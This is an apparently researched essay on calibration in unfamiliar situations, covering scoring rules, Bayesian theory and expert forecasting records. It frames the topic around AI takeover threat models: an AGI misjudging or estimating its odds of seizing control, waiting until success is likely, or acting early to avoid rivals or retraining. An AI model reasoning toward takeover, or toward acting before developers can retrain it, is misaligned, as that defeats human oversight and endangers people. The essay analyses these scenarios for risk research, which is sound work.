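# Whether greater intelligence brings better calibration in unfamiliar situations

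## Calibration, unfamiliar situations and the two sides of the dispute

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person or machine gives to claims match how often those claims turn out to be true. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Meteorologists, psychologists and computer scientists have measured calibration for decades, mostly on large sets of questions that soon have clear answers. They know less about calibration on problems unlike any the reasoner has seen before, including whether more capable reasoners stay calibrated on them.

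The question bears on the risks of AI. A misaligned AI system, one whose goals conflict with those of its builders, might overestimate its chances, try too early to gain control that people could not take back, and fail publicly. People would then be warned and have time to act. A system that knew its limits might wait until it was likely to win, so people might never see a failed attempt.

### Calibration, discrimination and accuracy

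*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the classic definition of calibration. If a forecaster is well calibrated, then in the long run 30% of the events to which they assign a probability of 30% occur. The definition applies to a set of forecasts, so one rainy day can't show whether 30% was the right probability of rain for that day.

Suppose three forecasters each state a chance of rain for the same ten days.

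| Day | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Did it rain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 100% | Yes |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 100% | Yes |
| 3 | 80% | 50% | 100% | Yes |
| 4 | 80% | 50% | 100% | Yes |
| 5 | 80% | 50% | 90% | No |
| 6 | 20% | 50% | 90% | No |
| 7 | 20% | 50% | 90% | No |
| 8 | 20% | 50% | 90% | No |
| 9 | 20% | 50% | 90% | No |
| 10 | 20% | 50% | 100% | Yes |

Ana is calibrated because it rained on four of the five days when she forecast an 80% chance of rain, and on one of the five when she forecast 20%. Ben is also calibrated, because he always forecast 50% and it rained on half of the days, but his forecasts don't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. Similarly, someone who says 50% before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but doesn't know how any toss will land.

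Cleo is badly calibrated, because it never rained on the days to which she gave 90%. But her numbers still separate the wet days from the dry ones perfectly, and anyone who had learned her habits could plan by them. Discrimination is this ability to give higher confidence to the cases that come true than to those that do not, whatever the average level of confidence. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, describe a more extreme case, in which a person gives 100% to every correct answer and 99% to every wrong one. That person discriminates perfectly but is massively overconfident.

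Accuracy is a separate measure of how often a forecaster is right when she has to commit herself. If any number above 50% counts as a forecast of rain, Ana was right on eight days and Cleo on five, while Ben never committed himself. In machines, too, accuracy can rise while calibration gets worse. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared a small image classifier designed in 1998 with a 110-layer network designed in 2016 on the same pictures. The newer network labelled more of them correctly, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence closely matched its accuracy.

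In studies like that one, and in most studies of language models, the event to forecast is that the reasoner's own answer is right. Overconfidence then means stating higher probabilities of being right than the results bear out. (Where the answer is a range, such as "between 200 and 300 miles", it means giving ranges that are too narrow.)

### How researchers score forecasts

The oldest of the common measures is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

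Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability stated for case i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score at the US Weather Bureau because other schemes tempted forecasters to state something other than what they thought. Under his score, a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is q and states p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so she gets the best expected score by stating what she believes. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

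Brier tried the formula on ten real daily forecasts. It rained on three of the ten days. On today's scale, which is half of his, the forecasts scored 0.095. A forecaster who had said 30% every day would have scored worse, at 0.21, despite being perfectly calibrated over those ten days.

Expected calibration error (ECE) looks at calibration alone. The researcher sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

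ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m. If a model gives 80% confidence to each of 100 answers and 80 are right, that group adds nothing to the error. If only 65 are right, the group has a gap of 15 percentage points.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case that succeeded had higher confidence than a randomly chosen case that failed, counting a tie as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means every successful case had higher confidence than every failed one.

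For the ten days above, with the frequency of rain in place of accuracy, the scores are as follows.

| | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.16 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Ben | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Cleo | 0.405 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

ECE gives Ana and Ben the same score, and AUROC ranks Cleo first. The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell cases apart. It equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for telling cases apart, plus a term for how unpredictable the weather was. Ana's score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16, and Cleo's is 0.405 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.405. A model's Brier score can therefore improve because the model has learned more about the subject, even if its calibration hasn't changed.

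Real systems show the same mixtures. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) illustrates the measures with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, on multiple-choice questions. The model's confidence helped distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.778), but it was still overconfident.

AUROC can also mislead when the reasoners being compared differ in ability. Servajean and Servajean point out that skill at a task limits how much anyone can know about which of their answers are right, so a more able model may get a higher AUROC without being any better at judging itself. They prefer the ratio of the information in a model's confidence ratings to the information its performance shows it has. A ratio of 1 means the model used all of that information. In one of their tests, three language models had to say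 whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. By the standard measure of sensitivity, GPT-5 was more than twice as good at this task as the models from DeepSeek and Mistral, but its lead on the ratio was too small to settle whether the difference mattered in practice. None of the three models reached a ratio of 1 on any task.

All of these measures need many cases, and no one can check calibration from a single case. Even if Ana's probabilities were exactly right, it would rain on precisely four of her five 80% days only 41% of the time, and the whole pattern in her column would appear in about one run in six.

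### Three kinds of unfamiliar situation

People who argue about calibration in "unfamiliar" situations often have different situations in mind.

**Familiar questions from a shifted distribution.** A model trained to read X-rays at one hospital may be used at another with different machines and sicker patients. The questions are of a familiar kind, but the mix has changed, so confidence that matched results at the first hospital may not match them at the second. Computer scientists call this distribution shift. The simplest repair for an overconfident network, which Guo and colleagues recommend, rescales all of its probabilities by a single number chosen on a set of held-out cases. They assume that those cases and later ones come from the same distribution, so the repair isn't guaranteed to work after a shift. But staff at the new hospital can count how many of the model's diagnoses turn out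 right or wrong and use the results to choose a new number.

Some questions have no good reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. A forecaster asked whether a new kind of treaty on AI will last ten years could start from arms treaties, trade treaties or all agreements between the same countries, and would get a different rate from each. Researchers can still gather several hundred such questions and check whether the things forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time. The result describes the average over the collection, and is a weaker guide to any one question, especially one that is more unusual than the rest.

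In a **one-off action by the reasoner itself**, such as a takeover attempt, someone estimates the chance that her own plan will work and then decides whether to carry it out. She has to judge her own abilities as well as the world, and other people may change what they do in response to her. She sees the outcome only if she goes ahead, so if she drops a good plan because she thinks it hopeless, she never finds out that she was wrong. If she goes ahead with a bad plan, she may discover her mistake too late for it to be of use.

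Good results on shifted cases may not carry over to one-off actions. On shifted cases, a reasoner or the people in charge of it can compare forecasts with outcomes and correct them, but the outcome of a one-off action is known only after the decision has been made. A model could stay calibrated on X-rays from fifty hospitals and still badly misjudge its chances of running a hospital successfully. Even ordinary tests show little sign of a general ability to be well calibrated. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that both calibration and discrimination vary with the task, the subject and the model.

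Some calibration could still transfer to unfamiliar situations. A reasoner might learn a general habit of lowering its confidence when a problem looks strange, and apply it even where it gets no feedback. Whether capable reasoners do this is an empirical question.

### The dispute

On 25 August 2023 Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, published *Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world* (2023), which he also posted on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he meant an AI mostly smarter than any single human. He assumed that progress would run at no more than about five times its recent pace, that several different systems would be near the front, and that they would not be much more averse to risk than people are. On those assumptions, he gave a chance of over 10% to something like an AI wrongly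 concluding that it can take over the world and trying to do so.

McCluskey gave two reasons to doubt that intelligence would prevent the mistake. First, he wrote that being well calibrated is not highly correlated with capability in people, a claim that can be checked against the records of experts and forecasters. Second, he expects an AGI to be well calibrated on whatever it can easily test, but sees no reason why an early one would be well calibrated about novel interactions with humans. He compares such an AGI to a child with an IQ of 200 and unusual access to resources. It might beat a government at swaying public opinion, where it could try things and watch the results. But fighting a war requires models of cause and effect that are hard to test beforehand, and he expects the first AGIs to be weaker at building those.

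McCluskey grants that an AI would become well calibrated if it took long enough to mature. He doubts it would have enough time, because rivals with other goals might be about to act, and if there are several AIs, the most overconfident may act first.

A LessWrong commenter did not believe that a mind clever enough for the scenario could be so wrong about its odds. The commenter found slight errors plausible but large ones much less so, partly because training would eliminate badly calibrated systems, which would, for example, lose money on the stock market. The commenter thought an AI was more likely to gamble knowingly. A system that puts its chances at 10% may still try if it expects a rival to take over otherwise and cares a great deal about preventing that. A failed attempt would therefore not by itself show that the AI had misjudged its chances.

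The stock market is a convenient example for the reply, since traders can check their judgement against prices every day. It is less relevant to tasks where feedback is rare, which is where McCluskey places the danger. In another discussion on the forum, a critic of the worry argued that general overconfidence is easy to notice and takes almost no effort to correct, because a reasoner who is repeatedly too sure can lower its confidence. The same critic allowed that poor predictions in areas with little data were a separate and more plausible problem. Lowering confidence does not help much there. If an AI is calibrated on tasks it can test and overconfident on those it cannot, lowering its confidence equally on both makes the good estimates worse and may leave the bad ones too high, so the AI has to know which estimates to distrust.

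*Will there be warning shots?* gives a more absolute version of the reply. It is part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They think an AI able to do that would not make clumsy mistakes that let people shut it down at the last second: "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." They accept that a much less intelligent AI could cause a disaster that served as a warning. Their view and McCluskey's could both be right, because McCluskey is writing about the first systems that might try, while Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about systems that would be very unlikely to fail.

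Much then depends on which abilities arrive first. Another LessWrong contributor distinguished three skills: taking over the world, deception, and knowing whether one can take over yet. The contributor argued that if deception and self-knowledge come first, the first takeover attempt should succeed even when all three skills improve gradually, because no system would try until it was likely to win. McCluskey expects at least one of the leading systems to try before it can judge its chances.

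## What probability theory does and does not promise a better reasoner

The best theoretical argument that ability brings calibration starts from how developers train neural networks. For each training case, the network assigns a probability p to the right answer, and its loss is −ln p, known as cross-entropy. Like the Brier score, cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule. Suppose 70% of a certain kind of blurry picture show trucks, and the network can't distinguish these pictures any further. Its average loss is 0.61 if it gives trucks a probability of 70%, 0.69 if it gives them 50% and 0.76 if it gives them 90%. Training therefore pushes its confidence towards the true frequency. Language models learn to predict text under the same rule, although post-training often uses other rewards, which can change their confidence.

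### From training cases to new ones

Calibration in training is of little use unless it lasts on new cases. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, split the problem in two:

calibration error on new cases ≤ calibration error on training cases + calibration generalization gap

The calibration gap is the absolute difference between the two calibration errors, so the inequality always holds. The new findings came from experiments with networks that sorted small pictures into cars and trucks. The networks were almost perfectly calibrated on their training pictures, even early in training, when they still made many mistakes. The calibration gap was no larger than the difference between their error rates on new pictures and on training pictures.

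One network was trained repeatedly on the same 10,000 pictures. At first it was well calibrated on new pictures too. After it began to memorise the training set, it kept getting better at labelling new pictures, but it gave nearly all of its answers at least 90% confidence, and its calibration on new pictures got worse. A network trained on fresh pictures throughout stayed calibrated.

If this pattern holds generally, a model that makes errors on 5% of training cases and 6% of new ones will have a calibration error of at most about one percentage point on the new ones. Models that generalise better should then be better calibrated, without separate training to make them less confident. Carrell and colleagues describe both findings as common but not universal.

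The argument depends on new cases resembling old ones. The new pictures in these experiments came from the same source as the training pictures. If the same model got 40% of unfamiliar cases wrong, the bound would allow a calibration error of up to 35 points, though the actual error could be smaller. The 2022 paper *What You See is What You Get* makes the condition explicit. It proves that a classifier's calibration is similar on training and test cases if the classifier behaves alike on both in a strong sense.

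A proper scoring rule can't guarantee calibration in unfamiliar situations, because it scores only the cases that come up. Two networks can give identical probabilities on every training case, yet on a kind of problem absent from training, one may assign 99% to an answer and the other 60%. Their training loss is the same, so the score doesn't favour the less confident network.

A more capable reasoner might do better by modelling its own errors. It could predict whether its answer is right, as it would predict any other event, and learn that it often fails when a problem needs many steps or when pieces of evidence conflict. Some of these warning signs would carry over to subjects it had never studied. A doctor who knows that she goes wrong when two test results disagree can use that knowledge on a disease she has never seen. But she learned it from old mistakes, so it helps only if new mistakes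 come with the same signs. If a new disease produces clear, consistent and misleading results, this knowledge will make her more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

### Why a coherent reasoner expects to be calibrated

A second argument, which doesn't involve training, comes from Bayesian probability. A Bayesian reasoner begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible course of events, and updates it as she learns what happens. She is coherent if all her probabilities obey the laws of probability.

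Dawid proved that a Bayesian forecaster must expect to be calibrated. Each day she gives a probability of rain for the next day, using everything that has happened so far. Someone then picks a set of days to check, such as those for which she said about 30% or those that followed rain. Any set is allowed as long as the choice of each day doesn't depend on that day's weather. If the set grows forever, she must be certain, by her own prior, that the gap between her average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days will shrink to zero. Given all she knows, the expected difference between tomorrow's outcome and her forecast is zero, so she expects her errors to average out over many days.

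Dawid thought this was a problem for the theory. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and a sensible one would allow for that. But a coherent forecaster whose median estimates have proved too low on 80% of days must treat that record as an extraordinary coincidence. If she corrects tomorrow's forecast because of it, she departs from her prior, which was supposed to take such a record into account already. Dawid concluded that a forecaster should treat her own probabilities as tentatively as doctors treat those of a statistical system for diagnosis, which they use while it works and change when it doesn't. He admitted that this isn't guaranteed to give better results.

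The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, found the theorem less troubling. To have a full prior, a forecaster would need to foresee every future discovery and decide how each would change her mind, which nobody can do. He also pointed out that coherence demands little. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even one is coherent, even though her forecasts will soon be wrong.

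Without feedback, a forecaster may not even expect to be calibrated. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, reviewed the case where she doesn't learn outcomes as she goes. If she regards a set of events as interchangeable, she expects to be calibrated on them only if she also regards them as independent. Suppose a hundred plans will all succeed if one assumption is true and all fail if it is false, and she thinks the assumption has a 50% chance of being true. She rightly gives each plan a 50% chance, but she doesn't expect to be calibrated, because she knows that either all or none will succeed. She would learn almost everything from the first plan's outcome, but without that feedback she could make the same mistake a hundred times.

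### Weather that defeats the forecaster

A coherent forecaster's certainty that she is calibrated can be mistaken. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no prior gives calibrated forecasts for every possible sequence of events. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, illustrates this with an opponent who controls the weather. Each day the opponent reads the forecast, makes it snow if the stated chance of snow is below 50%, and prevents snow otherwise. The forecaster therefore stays badly miscalibrated however long she watches.

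Belot went further and showed that the sequences that defeat any given forecaster are "typical" in a sense from topology, a branch of mathematics. To illustrate, imagine a game in which two players take turns extending a record of snowy and clear days, each adding as many days as they like. One wants the forecaster to end up calibrated, and the other wants the forecaster to fail. The player who wants failure can always win. Whatever the record so far, she can add enough days that contradict the forecasts to push the average error on either the low or the high forecasts to at least 25 percentage points, and she can do this again after every move by her opponent.

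This does not mean that failure is likely. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues object that, by the same standard, the proportion of heads in a typical sequence of coin tosses swings forever between almost 0 and almost 1, which nobody expects of a real coin. In *Bayesian humility* (2015), Adam Elga traces the forced certainty to countable additivity, an axiom that extends the ordinary addition rule for probabilities to infinitely many events. A Bayesian who rejects the axiom can doubt that her opinions will converge on the truth. In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando argues that convergence is typical for several classes of problem, but that every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which it is not.

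Cisewski and colleagues raise a good objection to treating Belot's result as a prediction about real forecasters, but it does not affect Oakes's proof. A coherent reasoner is sure of her calibration because she is coherent, and she would be just as sure if she were wrong. So if an AI system reports that its probabilities are calibrated on a new kind of problem, the report alone is weak evidence that they are.

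### What feedback can guarantee

The opponent in Belot's example wins because he knows which number the forecaster will state. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that the forecaster can win by choosing her number partly at random, so that he has to choose the weather without knowing it. She can then bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies, whatever he does.

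Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, gives a simple method. The forecaster uses only the numbers 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, and records how often it rained after she stated each one. If the recorded frequency for some number is within five points of it, she states that number. Otherwise she finds two neighbouring numbers where the lower has been too low and the higher too high. For example, it may have rained on 60% of the days when she said 35%, but on only 20% of the days when she said 45%. She picks one of the two at random, with odds based on the size of the past errors, so that the expected improvement in one record offsets the expected worsening of the other whether or not it rains.

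A forecaster can follow this method without understanding the weather. The guarantee depends on making a great many forecasts and seeing the outcome after each one, even for a more intelligent forecaster.

In Foster and Vohra's original bound, the total calibration error over T forecasts grows in proportion to T^(2/3), so the average error per forecast shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/3). A forecaster therefore needs a thousand times as many forecasts to make the guaranteed average ten times smaller. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, made the first improvement to that rate in over two decades. They also showed that no method can guarantee a total error that grows more slowly than about T^0.544, so a tenfold reduction in the guaranteed average takes at least about 156 times as many forecasts. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit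 Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, brought the exponent for the total down to about 0.663, so the same reduction takes about 930 times as many forecasts instead of a thousand.

These figures assume the worst possible opponent, and ordinary events are easier to predict. But no guarantee of this kind applies to a plan that can be tried only once.

### When the prior leaves out the truth

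Dawid also described when a Bayesian's confidence in her calibration is justified. If her prior covers a family of models that includes the true one, her forecasts will, under mild conditions, become calibrated as data accumulate. If the family omits the true model, more data may not help.

In his example, a forecaster assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, whatever the weather was the day before. After r rainy days out of n, she puts the chance of rain tomorrow at (r + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose that rain actually follows a wet day 80% of the time and a dry day 20% of the time. Half of all days are then wet, so her forecasts settle near 50% and look calibrated. Yet after a wet day she still says 50% when the right figure is 80%, and even another million days of data would not correct the error.

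A more able forecaster has an advantage here because she might think to check the days after rain separately, notice the error and adopt a model that accounts for the previous day's weather. But she needs a record that shows the error, and she has to think of the better model. Without a record, she can only imagine what her models might leave out.

A reasoner who spreads belief over every hypothesis she can describe may still fail to reach the truth. Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) recounts results by the statistician David Freedman on processes with unknown but stable chances. If the process has a finite number of possible outcomes, as a die does, a prior that leaves some probability around every hypothesis will lead her to the truth. With infinitely many possible outcomes, such a prior can bring her ever closer to certainty about a false hypothesis.

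In some situations a reasoner can measure part of her ignorance. Good-Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen:

chance of a new kind ≈ N₁/N

Here N is the number of observations so far and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies and ten species appear only once among them, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 10%. This is because, if we set aside each butterfly in turn, its species is missing from the other 99 in ten of the 100 cases.

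The naturalist can make her estimate without knowing anything about the species she hasn't caught, but it holds only if the next butterfly comes from the same population and is caught in the same way. If she sails to another island, the 10% no longer applies. Similarly, an AI system that logs how it fails at office work could estimate how likely the next office task is to expose a new kind of failure, but not how likely an attempt to seize control is to do so. And even a good estimate of the chance of novelty doesn't predict what will happen when something new turns up.

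### The chance that the analysis is wrong

For a single plan, the practical question is how far to trust the analysis behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this for catastrophes, such as the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion gives the probability only on the assumption that its argument is sound. The full probability of an event X is

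P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where A means that the argument is sound. In their example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report.

The formula also works for a plan that looks almost certain to succeed. If an analysis gives a plan a 99% chance, but there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the plan would then succeed 30% of the time, the result is

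0.99 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.921

The chance of success is 92.1%, so the chance of failure is 7.9% instead of 1%. Other assumptions give very different results.

| Chance that the analysis is wrong | Plan never works if it is wrong | Plan works 30% of the time if it is wrong | Plan works 60% of the time if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.1% | 92.1% | 95.1% |
| 30% | 69.3% | 78.3% | 87.3% |
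| 50% | 49.5% | 64.5% | 79.5% |

Ord and colleagues looked for a basis for the 10% figure in error rates from comparable work. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received the scrutiny that top journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

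They also divide an argument into its general theory, its model of the particular case and its calculations, and multiply the chances that each is good enough. If those chances are 99%, 92% and 99%, the whole argument has about a 90% chance of being sound. A superhuman reasoner could surely make fewer calculation errors, but in this example most of the 10% chance of error comes from the model of the particular case. An error rate for published papers is also weak evidence of how reliable a model of governments' responses to an AI takeover attempt would be.

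The 30% is even harder to estimate, as Ord and colleagues say of the same term in their example. It averages over flaws that the planner has not discovered. The plan may still work if she underestimated how long a step takes, but it probably won't if she overlooked a way to cut the power. A record of earlier plans that rested on faulty analyses would help if their flaws were similar, but someone planning an unprecedented act has no such record.

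A second analysis can reduce doubt about the first. If two analyses each have a 10% chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. An AI system could easily run thousands of analyses. But if they all use the same trained model and data, they may share a flaw, and then their agreement adds little evidence. No argument can fully allow for its own flaws, as Ord and colleagues note, because that would take a further argument, which might also be flawed.

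Rough numbers may still be better than none. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on the risks of AI, compares them with the judgements of the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers had no large trials to draw on either. The essay argues that when people can't avoid a choice, they have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities. That is a good reason to use the formula, but it doesn't make the 92.1% calibrated.

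### Unpredictable systems and wider ranges

Some things are hard for any reasoner to predict, and failing to predict them is different from being miscalibrated. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend useful prediction by only about ten days. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue in *superintelligence is not omniscience* that chaos limits what any intelligence can foresee. They note that weather simulations forecasting more than about ten days ahead do worse than historical averages for the same place.

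A forecaster can stay calibrated despite this. Asked for the temperature in 30 days' time, she gives the range that history suggests for the season, and she is right as often as she claims to be. She becomes overconfident only if she thinks she can predict more precisely than that. Calibration is harder in some chaotic systems because their long-run averages also change unpredictably, so history is a poor guide even to how wide the range should be.

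Readers of the essay replied that a capable agent need not predict everything. A good pinball player keeps the ball where she can control it, and an AI could likewise choose plans that don't depend on chaotic events. This is a fair point about power, and choosing such plans also helps with calibration, since outcomes an agent controls are easier to forecast. The strategy works less well against people who watch the agent and correct for what it does. One reader added that these people could even base their decisions on random numbers to stop the agent from predicting them.

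A superhuman reasoner that understood this might widen its ranges and lower its confidence whenever a problem looked new. That would protect it from overconfidence but make it less decisive.

In the plan above, an AI that acts only when its chance of success is at least 90% will go ahead at 92.1%. If it raises its allowance for a faulty analysis from 10% to 20%, the estimate falls to 85.2% and it waits. Its decision therefore depends on a number that no data support. The AI can safely make a large allowance for error if it loses nothing by waiting, but if it expects a rival to act first, as in McCluskey's scenario, or expects its developers to retrain it, each increase in that allowance may make it miss the chance to act at all.

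Good average scores don't remove the difficulty. *U-Calibration* (2023) describes a series of predictions with a low Brier score that would still leave one particular decision-maker worse off than relying on the base rate. An AI that uses a single threshold to decide whether to take a single irreversible action could be in the same position.

Training with a proper scoring rule also penalizes blanket caution. A model that says 75% for claims that are true 95% of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.0875, and saying 95% would lower it to 0.0475. The model therefore learns to be confident on familiar problems. It can learn to be cautious on unfamiliar ones if its training keeps presenting new kinds of problem, because it then learns how much worse it usually does on the first few of each kind. This still assumes that later kinds of problem resemble the earlier ones in how much they reduce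 its accuracy. A model that has learned how much to lower its confidence when it meets an unfamiliar programming language may lower it by the same amount when it first plans against people who are trying to stop it, and that may be far too little.

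## The track record of human experts and superforecasters

Many experts are overconfident about the subjects they know best, and some are well calibrated on one question and badly wrong on another about the same events. This contradicts the popular view that experts are well calibrated inside their own field and overconfident outside it. It also means that a reasoner can't protect itself from overconfidence just by noticing when it has left its field.

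### Weather forecasters

The best evidence that people can be well calibrated comes from weather forecasters. The US National Weather Service began issuing chances of rain nationwide in 1965. Its forecasters give new probabilities on every public forecasting shift and can find out within a day or two whether it rained. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reviewed these routine forecasts and several experiments, and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature.

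In a Denver experiment reported in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, Murphy and Winkler (1974) asked four forecasters with an average of 26 years' experience to forecast high and low temperatures. Two of them gave ranges that they thought had a 50% and a 75% chance of containing the temperature. They first named a temperature that the actual one was equally likely to be above or below, then split each side into two equally likely parts, and split the outer parts again. Over 132 forecasts, the 50% ranges contained the temperature 45.5% of the time and the 75% ranges 73.5% of the time. The forecasters' 50% ranges averaged about 6°F wide, while ranges based on the previous five years' temperatures were about 15°F wide and less reliable.

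The other two forecasters did the task in reverse. Murphy and Winkler fixed the width of the ranges at 5°F and 9°F and asked how likely the temperature was to fall inside. On average, their probabilities were considerably too high. The question format may have caused this, but it is hard to be sure because only two people used each format and one of these two forecasters also tended to forecast temperatures that were too low.

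Fourteen forecasters in St Louis made a clearer mistake. In *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, Winkler and Murphy (1975) asked them for the chance of rain at each of five rain gauges, which was close to their daily work. Over one winter, the average forecast for a gauge differed from the frequency of rain there by only about one percentage point. The forecasters also gave the chance of rain at one or more of twenty gauges across the area. These forecasts averaged 24%, but it rained somewhere in the area 33% of the time.

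Rain at one gauge counts as rain in the area, so the chance for the area can't be lower than the chance for any single gauge. In 59 of the 771 sets of forecasts, the forecasters gave the area a lower chance than a gauge. In another 580, they gave the same number for every question. They had careful definitions in front of them, but they seem to have repeated the number they were used to giving. Their good calibration on the familiar question didn't carry over to a new one about the same storms.

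### Political experts

Political experts make fewer checkable forecasts and often wait years for the outcome. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 of them for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), in a project lasting almost 20 years. As Collins explains in a review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The expert divided ten points among the three. About 15% of the events that the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they called certain did not.

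In the 2005 study, experts struggled to forecast better in their own fields than experts from other fields did, according to *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023). They also had trouble beating forecasts that extended past rates of change in leaders, policies and economic figures. Tetlock and colleagues say the study did not show that experts were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, although many readers drew that conclusion.

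The experts' style of thinking mattered more than what they had studied. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes Tetlock's distinction between "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many small ones and doubt their own forecasting skill. Foxes scored better, but all of the experts did worse than simple algorithms.

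Expertise did help with one set of very long-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked some participants how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. By 2022 all of these questions had answers, and specialists had beaten generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, even though both change slowly and have well-studied causes. The samples were small and the forecasters were in a hurry, so the contrast is only suggestive. It also depends on how history turned out. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and would have vanished if there had been a nuclear war.

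### Security officials and chess players

Tetlock's experts may have been unusual, since many were academics and commentators who faced no penalty for being wrong. National security officials have more reason to judge uncertainty well. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The sample included nearly everyone assigned to the four military education programmes that took part. Each official estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

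When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they gave it a 10% chance, it was true 32% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they knew something about the subject, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. About 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys were roughly as overconfident.

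Part of the problem was that people tended to overestimate the chance of whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked half of one group for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions of this kind they added up to 110%.

Friedman found much the same result in almost any subset of his questions, and a somewhat worse one for forecasts of future events, so a selection of surprising facts is unlikely to explain the officials' overconfidence. A more serious limitation is that the officials answered quickly and had little at stake, so they may do better in their real work. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident, which shows that two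 groups in the same profession can err in opposite directions.

Officials rarely see a score for their judgements, so it would be natural to blame their overconfidence on a lack of feedback. Tournament chess players get feedback after every game. Their Elo rating, a number calculated from their results against other rated players, is public and precise. Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, asked 3,388 players in 22 countries how good they really were. The players had an average of almost 19 years of tournament experience, yet they put their ability 89 points above their ratings on average. Under the Elo formula, a player with an advantage of 89 points should score

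1 / (1 + 10^(−89/400)) ≈ 0.625

or 62.5 points from 100 games. The average player thus expected to beat someone with the same rating by nearly two to one.

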